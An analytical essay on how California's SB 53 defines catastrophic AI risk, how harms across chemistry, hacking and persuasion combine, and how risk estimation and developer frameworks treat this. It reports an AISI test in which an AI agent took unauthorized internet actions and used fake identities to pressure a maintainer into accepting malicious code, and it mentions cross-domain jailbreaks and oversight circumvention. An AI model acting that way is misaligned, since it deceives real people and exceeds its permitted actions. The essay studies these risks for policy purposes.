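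| 3. 40 serious injuries, $900 million in damage | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered | "or" | More injuries were serious, or lost data adds to the damage |
| 4. Three linked attacks, $400 million each | Unclear | Covered | Probably covered | "single incident" | One instruction makes one incident; the removal of "scheme" suggests three |
| 5. Mass manipulation, 80 dead | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered | "would constitute the crime of murder" | Encouraging a murder makes a person a party to it |

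### Do deaths through an unlisted route count?

Case 1 depends on whether SB 53 counts only deaths that result from a listed act. The cyberattack is the only listed act, and 25 of the 60 people who died would have survived without it. If only those 25 deaths count, the law does not apply. No published analysis appears to address this question.

The wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) favors counting all 60 deaths because it doesn't directly connect them to the listed conduct. Legislators could have made that connection, as the same senator's earlier bill, SB 1047, did in item B by counting casualties "resulting from cyberattacks".

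But if any listed act were enough for the law to cover every death in an incident, a trivial act could bring in a disaster that would otherwise not be covered. Suppose a model helps a group plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that kills 90 people. While working on the plan unsupervised, the model also steals $300 from a stranger's bank account, and the money plays no part in the attack. Theft is a listed act, but it would be absurd for coverage of the deaths to depend on it.

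Commentators' summaries don't resolve this. LawAI describes the definition as limited to "particular types" of risk, such as the risk that a model will help create a weapon, which fits the narrow reading slightly better. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* uses looser wording, referring to an incident "related to" the listed conduct. Neither summary discusses an incident with both listed and unlisted routes to harm.

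The ordinary meaning of "involving" offers a sensible middle position. A truck is involved in a road accident if it was part of the collision, even if it did not cause every injury, but not if it was parked across the street. On this reading, the listed act must be a real part of how the harm came about, and if it is, all the deaths in the incident can count. The cyberattack in case 1 meets that test, but the $300 theft does not.

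The developer's model must still contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. If the group in case 1 had made its weapon without the model, the model would have contributed only to the 25 deaths due to the missing ambulances, and SB 53 would not apply. The model's help with the weapon is too weak to satisfy item A, but it means the model contributed to all 60 deaths, because everyone who died was exposed to the weapon. Help of a kind the law doesn't list can therefore determine whether the 50-person threshold is passed.

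### Can help from several models or developers be added together?

The group in case 1 might get its weapons help from one model and use another for the cyberattack. Again, no published analysis seems to directly address whether this combined pathway is covered.

If one company built both models, it should add their contributions together. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model", but California statutes generally treat the singular as including the plural. The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers those "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so legislators evidently expected that one incident could involve several. If each model were assessed alone, a company could sell a chemistry model and a coding model separately and avoid assessing what customers could do with both. A lawyer could reply that the definition, unlike the reporting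 duty, never mentions more than one model.

If different companies built the models, the text gives no basis for pooling their contributions. The definition concerns what "a frontier developer's" own work will contribute, so each company's contribution must be material by itself. But if two companies each contributed materially to the same 60 deaths, all 60 should count for each company rather than being divided between them.

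This leaves a gap when many models each give a little help. Suppose the group asks six companies' models for one small piece of advice each, and no piece is material alone. SB 53 would cover none of the companies, even if the six pieces together made the attack possible. A court could narrow the gap by judging each piece in context, since a small piece may be material if it completes a plan nearly finished with other models' help.

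The case is hardest when company X's model gives the weapons help and company Y's model carries out the cyberattack. Company X's model contributed to all 60 deaths, but the help it gave is not on the list. The cyberattack is on the list, but company Y's model contributed to only 25 deaths. If each company must meet the whole definition through its own models, SB 53 covers neither company, although it would cover a single company that had built both models.

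The definition is broader if "a frontier model" is read literally, so that the listed act can be done by another company's model. One of the exclusions supports this reading. It refers back to "the frontier model", and the drafters could have used that wording in the main definition if they had meant the same model throughout. On the literal reading, the definition covers company X, because its help contributed to more than 50 deaths in an incident where some frontier model did a listed act. It still doesn't cover company Y, which is strange, given that company Y's model attacked the emergency services.

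Company X could fairly object that it cannot test a rival's model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an AI incident may be spread across several organizations, none of which can see them all. But the risk only has to be foreseeable, and company X can read published test results. It could assume in its scenarios that attackers also have access to the strongest rival models. If the cyberattack came from a model below the compute threshold, even the literal reading would not cover the pathway, because no frontier model would have done a listed act.

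SB 1047 dealt more directly with harm involving other models. It excluded harm that a model caused in combination with other software only if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. A model that wrote the plan another model followed would therefore probably have been covered. In the example with two companies, the state could have relied on item A against company X without showing that any model carried out a cyberattack.

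Under the EU AI Act, each provider assesses its own model, and the definition does not combine the contributions of several providers. But a rival's model could be one of the "other factors" in the Code of Practice's definition of a source of risk. Company X would therefore have good reason to include the cyberattack in its scenarios, though it could still argue that its own share of the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities.

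## Estimating the risk of a combined pathway

The five cases above assumed that the risk was foreseeable and material. A developer has to establish that for itself, by estimating how likely a pathway is and how much likelier the model makes it. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long made such estimates for accidents with several causes, using a family of methods called probabilistic risk assessment. Researchers have recently begun adapting these methods to AI. For a combined pathway, the work goes as follows:

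1. Define the harm, using the threshold in the law.
2. Work backwards from the harm to the chains of events that could produce it.
3. Mark the steps where a model could help.
4. Estimate the chance of completing each step with and without the model.
5. Multiply along each chain, add across chains, and account for the number of attempts.
6. State how uncertain the result is.

### Working backwards from the harm

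Risk analysts can build a scenario forward or backward. In an event tree, they start with an initial failure and follow what might happen next. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work back through the events that must have led to it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, use a process much like a fault tree to divide an attack into steps. They intend the method for all four specified risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

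Working backwards from the harm makes combined pathways easier to find. In the gas attack, a chemistry team working forwards from the model's abilities would ask how much the model helps a chemist, and would probably stop once the gas was released. A team that starts with more than 50 casualties has to ask why so many people were still in the building. One answer is that no alarm sounded, which leads the team to ask who could have silenced it. The team then considers hacking, even if it hadn't planned to study chemistry and hacking together.

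The chain should end at the harm set by the legal threshold, not just at a successful attack. Murray and colleagues advise leaving out steps that help an attacker but are not necessary for success. If success means releasing the gas, an analyst would leave out silencing the alarm, because the gas escapes whether or not the alarm sounds. But silencing the alarm is necessary if success means causing more than 50 casualties and a working alarm would have saved most people.

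Because SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident, the analyst needs the probability that one incident will exceed it. Murray and colleagues measure cyberattack risk mainly as expected damage per year, which is not directly comparable with that threshold.

Analysts also have to choose how finely to divide the chain. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of the model. But an expert asked whether a group could get into a building's network will consider many routes, and an analyst who divides that question into specific techniques will leave some of them out. Murray and colleagues divide the chain until an expert can estimate each step, but leave a step whole if there are good data on how often attackers complete it.

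### Success with and without the model

The analyst first uses historical records, incident reports and expert judgment to estimate how often people complete each step without AI. The analyst then estimates how often the same people would complete it with the model. Comparing the two estimates gives the uplift.

The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Murray and colleagues point out that these studies are expensive and, because each covers a particular model, soon out of date. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) instead. A developer can run a benchmark cheaply on every new model, but the tasks only approximate what an attacker would have to do.

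To turn a benchmark score into a probability, the researchers ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

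Murray and colleagues use the same experts for the whole chain, because estimating one step helps with the others. That would be difficult for a chain that involves both chemistry and hacking, since few people know enough about both. The developer would probably need two groups of experts, and each group would have to know what the attackers had achieved before its step.

### Multiplying along the chain

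Suppose a harm above the threshold requires three steps, each in a different risk domain. Without AI, a group would complete them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Now suppose a model doubles the chance of completing each step, to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The whole chain then succeeds 1.6% of the time, eight times as often as without the model. The developer's rules require stronger safeguards in a domain only if the model at least triples the chance of success there. Each of the developer's three teams finds a doubling and correctly reports that the model is below the capability threshold.

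A different model might triple the chance of completing the first step and give no help with the other two. The chain would then succeed only 0.6% of the time, but the model would cross a threshold, so the developer would put stronger safeguards on the less dangerous of the two models.

The problem is worse for models closer to the thresholds. A model that almost tripled the chance of success at every step would raise the whole chain's chance to almost 5.4%, nearly 27 times the original figure, without triggering stronger safeguards in any domain.

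### What changes the eightfold result

The increase is smaller if the model cannot help with every step. If one of the three steps depends on something a model can't provide, such as physical access to a guarded site, the chain's chance of success rises only fourfold, to 0.8%. A model also adds less to a step that people usually complete without it. If they already succeed 80% of the time, even a model that guaranteed success would improve their chances by only a quarter.

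#### Correlated steps

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance that a group completes that step once it has completed the earlier ones. A group that has managed the first step is probably more skilled than average, so it is more likely to manage the second.

Suppose one group in five is skilled and completes the steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. For the other groups, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages across all groups are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. But the chain succeeds about 1.1% of the time without any AI, over five times the rate from the simple calculation. Nearly all the successes come from the skilled groups.

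If the model doubles every probability for the unskilled groups but doesn't help the skilled ones, the chain's chance of success rises only from 1.1% to 1.24%, an increase of about 13%. A developer that looked only at averages would find each step 1.4 times as likely, multiply these increases together, and wrongly conclude that the risk had nearly tripled.

Correlation between refusals can also make the model more dangerous. Suppose it refuses 90% of harmful requests in each domain. If the refusals were independent, a group would get help with all three steps once in a thousand tries. If a single jailbreak worked in every domain, the group could get that help once in ten tries.

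Murray and colleagues suggest representing a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, as a separate part of the calculation. An analyst can also ask experts how likely attackers are to complete each step if they have completed the previous one.

#### Defenders and repeated attempts

The estimate so far assumes that nobody tries to stop the group. If the police or security staff interrupt half of all attempts, the chain's chance of success falls to 0.1% without the model and 0.8% with it. The model still makes success eight times as likely, but it now adds 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.4. Defenders might also use AI. If that let them stop 90% of the attempts made with the model, the chance of success with the model would be 0.16%.

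The risk also depends on the number of attempts. With five attempts a year, the original example gives one expected success every 100 years without the model and one every 12.5 years with it. If the attempts are independent, the model raises the chance of at least one success within ten years from about 10% to about 55%.

A model may also encourage more people to try, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately from the chance of success. If the model also doubled the number of attempts to ten a year, the expected number of successes would be 0.16, 16 times the original figure.

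| Assumption | Chance per attempt without the model | Chance per attempt with the model | Expected successes a year without the model | Expected successes a year with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model doubles all three steps | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Model cannot help with one step | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Skill varies, and the model helps only unskilled groups | 1.1% | 1.24% | 0.055 | 0.062 |
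| Defenders stop half of all attempts | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Model doubles all three steps and the number of attempts | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Each row assumes five attempts a year, except that the last assumes ten with the model.

### Adding chains and stating the uncertainty

The same harm can usually happen in more than one way. Suppose a second chain has a 0.5% chance of success with the model. If the group can try both chains and the chains are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.984 × 0.995), or about 2.09%. With probabilities this small, adding them gives almost the same answer.

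If the group has to choose one chain, the analyst should instead average the two probabilities, weighting each by how likely the group is to choose that chain. If both chains begin with the same step, the analyst should count that step only once.

The total also leaves out any chain that nobody has thought of. Risk analysts can include an allowance for missing chains, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. That could be a serious omission for combined pathways, because assessors who work in separate domains are especially likely to miss them.

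A single figure such as 1.6% also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimates. If each probability with the model could be half or double the best guess, the chain's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12.8%. The lower figure equals the chance without AI, so the model might make no difference.

All three guesses are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction unless they share a mistaken assumption. Analysts therefore often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each step from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show which totals are likely as well as which are possible.

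Murray and colleagues warn that their simulations probably underestimate risk when rare outcomes are far worse than typical ones, because the simulations capture uncertainty about the average but not the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. This matters for SB 53 because an attack that injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage would usually be an extreme outcome.

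### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly concern what society cares about. But they consider risk estimates too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds derived from an acceptable level of risk.

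The example shows why the capability thresholds have to be set together. Making one step three times as likely triples the risk of the whole chain, so the developer's rules suggest that it wants stronger safeguards when that risk triples. If a model might help equally with all three steps, the developer would need to act when each became about 1.44 times as likely, because 1.44 × 1.44 × 1.44 is about 3. Alternatively, it could keep the separate thresholds and add a rule for the combined increase.

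Either change would have a drawback. Many models might make an ordinary task 1.44 times as likely to succeed, and most of them would not contribute to a plausible disaster. The rule for the combined increase is better targeted, because developers can limit it to chains they consider realistic.

Koessler and colleagues describe a similar change in the rules for American rocket launches. The rules used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure), but these were replaced with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk barely changed, because the dangers are separate ways for a launch to hurt people and their probabilities can roughly be added. The probabilities of the steps in a combined pathway are multiplied, so adding up separate limits would not control its risk.

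A developer should also consider the absolute increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an eightfold increase in a chain's chance of success would matter much less if the chance started at one in a billion than if it rose from 0.2% to 1.6%.

The choice of baseline can change the estimate too. If a rival's model already doubles the chance of success at every step, the developer could claim that its own model adds nothing to the 1.6% risk. The rival could claim the same, and neither would take responsibility for the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could encourage every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so. A developer can show this problem by publishing two estimates,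 one compared with no AI and one with the AI already available.

### Evidence that capabilities combine

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues write in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that risks often arise from unexpected interactions between a system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may be below the level of concern by itself but above it in combination with another. These are good reasons to look for combined pathways, but experiments and incidents are better evidence that such pathways exist.

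*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could produce harmful material, such as hacking scripts and manipulative posts, much more often with a combination of models than with any one of them, even when each model was safe by itself. The models are now old, and the experiment did not test whether separate risk domains could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. But it shows that a developer can assess its own model correctly and still misjudge the risk of the whole task.

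#### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. It assumes that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous capabilities, so the results do not show how much a developer's safeguards would reduce the risk.

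The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate AI's effect on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used estimates from simulated experts, which were copies of an AI model given five different professional profiles. A human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder these attackers, but the researchers attribute part of the decrease to how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

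In some scenarios, the risk rose mainly because AI attracted more attackers, while in others it rose mainly because AI made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. A developer that tested only whether its model helped complete an attack would therefore miss some of the added risk.

The study covers only cyberattacks, so it can't show how often cyber capabilities combine with chemistry or biology. Even within cyberattacks, it had no suitable benchmark for persuasion, which many hackers use to trick people into letting them in. Its estimates of how well a model would persuade people are inferred from the model's scores on technical hacking tasks.

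#### An agent that combined hacking with social pressure

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent had combined hacking with persuasion during one of its cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models, asking each agent to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those tests, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet.

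In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

This is good evidence that risk domains can mix without a human planning it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete a technical task and turned to social pressure when the task seemed to require a person's approval. A developer that measured hacking and persuasion separately could learn how good the model was at each, but not that it would use one to help with the other.

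The incident also shows that a chain's success can depend heavily on the defender. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. An analyst who assumed that maintainers always catch malicious code would have been right this time, but could badly underestimate the risk from a more persuasive agent or a tired maintainer.

The figure of 10 in 122 is not a sound estimate of the probability of such behavior in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some tasks also had faulty instructions that made them seem impossible to solve as intended, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure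 how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to base decisions on them. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. That gap is larger than the eightfold increase in the example. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

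The simulated experts' estimates of the probability of completing a step were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage differed much more. This suggests that estimates of a chain's chance of success may be more consistent than estimates of how often people will try it. However, both groups could be wrong even where they agree, and there are few real cases to check their estimates against.

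The researchers also tested whether an expert would notice bad estimates. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer in a field with plenty of past attacks to learn from. An expert reviewing an unprecedented combination of chemistry and hacking would have much less to compare it with.

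Analysts can avoid false precision by using broad ranges. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. In the example, the probability moves from the first band to the second when the group gets the model. An analyst could conclude this without claiming to know that the probability is exactly 1.6%.

The uncertainty remains even if a developer declines to estimate the probabilities. A developer that sets a capability threshold at a threefold increase has already judged smaller increases acceptable, even if it never writes down the risk. If the developer shows its calculation, others can see which step they disagree with and what evidence might change their minds.

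Still, a rough estimate is better at showing that a risk needs attention than at showing that a model is safe. A high estimate for a plausible chain gives the developer a reason to test it further or add safeguards, but a low one might only mean that the analyst missed a route. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates when a high one could delay a release. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate events, which would make it harder for any one person to manipulate the total. For combined pathways, each assessor would still need to know which earlier steps had succeeded, but not the total.

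### Choosing which combinations to assess

Another objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Six risk domains give 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. If each evaluation took the 20 business days that the Code of Practice suggests for most model evaluations, testing all 35 combinations one after another would take 700 business days, or nearly three years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

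A developer doesn't need a separate test for every combination, because results for a single step can be used in every chain that includes it. The amount of testing therefore depends mainly on how many different steps there are. New tests are most useful where the steps interact, for example where a model has to use what it learned in one domain to plan its actions in another.

Some chains can also be ruled out with very little work. The analyst can assume that every step the model could help with will succeed, and then multiply the probabilities of the remaining steps. If the model cannot help with a step that succeeds only once in a million attempts, the whole chain can succeed at most once in a million attempts. This limit is only as reliable as the judgment that the model can't help with that step.

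For the remaining chains, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bottleneck analysis. The assessor takes one feature of the system at a time, such as cybersecurity knowledge, and asks what harms would become possible if that feature reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They pair this with a separate analysis of how features interact.

The effect of AI help on one step depends on whether "everything else" includes AI help on the other steps. In the example, if the other two steps keep the chances of success they have without AI, doubling the chance of success at one step adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chain's chance of success. If the model is already helping with the other two, doubling the last step's chance adds 0.8 points. An assessor looking for combined pathways should use the second comparison, because an attacker who has the model can use it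 for every step.

The developer can then focus its testing on the estimates that are uncertain and important to the decision. Murray and colleagues use their simulations to find which estimates contribute most to the uncertainty in the total. If one step's probability could be from 0.05 to 0.5 and another's is between 0.3 and 0.4, testing the first will usually be more informative.

There is no strong evidence that any of these methods works for combined pathways. They come from established practice in other industries, but Murray and colleagues have applied theirs in detail only to cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that too little data exists on actual harm from AI to validate such models well.

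Their way of choosing scenarios can also miss new pathways. They narrowed down as many as 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, partly by favoring attacks that had been common in the past. They included a few novel scenarios but acknowledge that the selection may still be biased towards familiar ones. Before July 2026, AISI had never seen an agent target real people with social engineering during its tests, so a developer choosing scenarios only from past cases would probably have left that pathway out.

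## Writing and checking a developer's framework

SB 53 requires large developers, those above its revenue threshold, to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law leaves most of the framework's content to developers and does not specify how to estimate risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this as trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, while giving the state ways to verify their claims. They list how detailed the frameworks should be among the early choices California faces in implementing the law.

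### How the duties could lead to a combined assessment

In AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Because the statute measures that risk by the total harm from an incident, a developer can't easily justify a chemistry threshold without considering what else the model might contribute to a chemical attack.

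The statute refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and sets no minimum for them. The framework only has to describe the developer's approach, so a developer could meet this requirement by writing "we test each domain separately." The next item on the statute's list concerns safeguards based on the results of the threshold assessments. If no threshold captures a pathway to harm, the framework may never lead the developer to guard against it.

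A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The summaries must include the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can appear in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. An outside reader might notice moderate results in both chemistry and hacking and ask what someone could do with the two together, but the developer has to summarize only the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework doesn't call for a combined assessment, the system card doesn't need to include one.

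Developers can also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed description of a combined pathway is close to instructions for an attack, so a careful developer might have good reason to remove it. The developer must still describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A system card that never mentions combined pathways, even in a note about redactions, is therefore stronger evidence that nobody assessed them than one with a redacted passage on the subject.

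Developers also use their strongest models internally, often before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These assessments seem the most likely to cross domains. The statute specifically mentions models that circumvent oversight, and a model that did so inside a company might need to deceive people, exploit software and work unattended for a long time, which would be hard to study as a single domain. But the developer only has to summarize assessments it has made, so if it hasn't assessed these risks in combination, the summary won't cover them that way. The public won't see the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law.

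The last of these duties bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tests chemistry and hacking separately, gets reassuring results, and announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk. The announcement is about the total harm from an incident, which the developer never examined. The developer could defend itself under SB 53 by arguing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defense weakens as evidence accumulates that different kinds of risk can combine. After AISI reported that an agent had mixed hacking with social pressure, it became less reasonable to assume that the two would never interact.

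A cautious lawyer would probably narrow the announcement to "below our threshold in each category". That wording is more accurate, and a careful reader could tell from it what the developer had left out, but it would not make the developer assess anything new.

The conduct list also makes developers more likely to return to separate tests for each risk. A company can assign item A to its chemical and biological team, the cyberattacks in item B to its security team, and item C to the people who study loss of control. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly summarizes the law's catastrophic risks as weapons attacks, autonomous crime and loss of control, and omits the casualty and damage figures.

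### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI uses very different harm figures in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 compliance document for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, takes its lower figures from SB 53. OpenAI added these without replacing the higher figures, and at the time described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

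| Part of the definition | SB 53 | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Limited to a single incident | Yes | No | Yes, for harms measured by these figures |
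| Requires listed conduct | Yes | No | No |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the voluntary policy's casualty threshold is about 40 times California's. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its damage threshold is about 200 times California's. The 80 deaths in the gas attack exceed the threshold in the compliance document but are far below the one in the voluntary policy.

The compliance document's figure leaves out serious injuries, which California counts. The omission may just be loose drafting, because the document also includes a promise to cover catastrophic risks as California defines them, and its figures appear as examples of severe harm.

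In another respect, OpenAI's definition is broader than the law, because it has no conduct list. It is very close to a pure harm threshold, so the gas attack would count under its wording. But OpenAI sorts the risks into four categories, which are the four specified risks in the EU Code. It divides three of these categories into capability tiers, and each tier belongs to a single category.

The lower casualty figure doesn't seem to have changed the highest cyber threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them on its own. The top cyber tier in the compliance document describes nearly the same ability. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from an acceptable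 level of harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, a definition of harm that starts at 50 deaths would probably have produced a lower threshold than one that starts at thousands. OpenAI could reply that its lower tiers cover the smaller disasters.

### How OpenAI's tiers would treat the gas attack

Both halves of the gas attack could fall into OpenAI's lowest tier. For cyber offense, Tier 1 includes material technical help with attacks that use known methods, which fits the attack on the outdated alarm. For chemical weapons, Tier 1 includes minor uplift and help with common failures, which roughly fits a chemist who is stuck at one stage. An evaluator could argue for Tier 2 here, which covers meaningful help that lets people with a basic technical background create known chemical threats. If the evaluator chose Tier 1, the model would be in Tier 1 for two categories at once, and OpenAI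 has no rule for that case.

Some tiers do combine autonomy with another risk domain. A model reaches the top tier for chemical and biological weapons if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. One sign of the middle tier for loss of control is the ability to hide flaws in software so well that they survive expert review, which is also a hacking skill. An evaluator following these descriptions would have to consider both how much a model knows and how independently it can act. None of the descriptions combines chemistry with hacking, or hacking with persuasion.

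OpenAI could not easily score a pathway that involves persuasion, because its compliance document lists harmful manipulation as a category but has no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory". It had dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says OpenAI did so because persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and rejects that argument. The argument makes some sense if severe harm means thousands of casualties and each domain has to cause them alone, but a domain that rarely kills anyone by itself can still be a necessary step in a deadly attack.

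Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. In AISI's tests, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer, and restrictions on political campaigning would do little about that.

OpenAI's voluntary policy has one rule that explicitly depends on two risk domains. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cyber rating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

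This rule crosses domains, but it makes the extra safeguards rarer because a model must be strong in both respects to trigger them. A rule for combined pathways would add safeguards to a model that fell short of both thresholds but could do serious damage by using both abilities together. The dispute also shows that a framework's wording matters a great deal when the company that wrote the rule is the first to interpret it.

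OpenAI's compliance document may also have a gap for internal use. Its assessment process applies to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives circumvention as one example. If an employee used an unreleased model to plan the gas attack, the model would not have circumvented oversight, so on a literal reading the process might not cover that scenario.

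OpenAI's practice seems broader than this wording. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

### Anthropic's longer list of domains

Anthropic also keeps its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic described a system of tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control by AI systems.

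Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* shows that the company's compliance framework covers more risk domains than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. The framework also assesses cyber offense, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. The longer list gives assessors more domains that they could combine, but neither of Anthropic's descriptions mentions a test or threshold for combined domains.

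Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, has sections on risk reports and on external review of them. This may offer another way to raise harms that combine risk domains, since an outside reviewer who reads about several domains in the same report is well placed to ask how they interact.

When a company keeps a voluntary policy alongside its compliance framework, how far the law can hold it to a promise depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, because the developer must follow that document and explain any material change to it. A promise to assess combined pathways would be easier to drop if it were in the voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading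 statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to statements in that policy.

### What the companies did before and after the laws

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many other companies already did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and lists capability thresholds as one of the elements they share.

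The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' safety practices, records the version of each framework in use in November 2025. The leading American developers had all finished their versions before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

| Company | Framework | Date of version | Days before SB 53 became law |
|---|---|---|---|
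| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | 167 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 138 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | July 14, 2025 | 77 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 20, 2025 | 40 |
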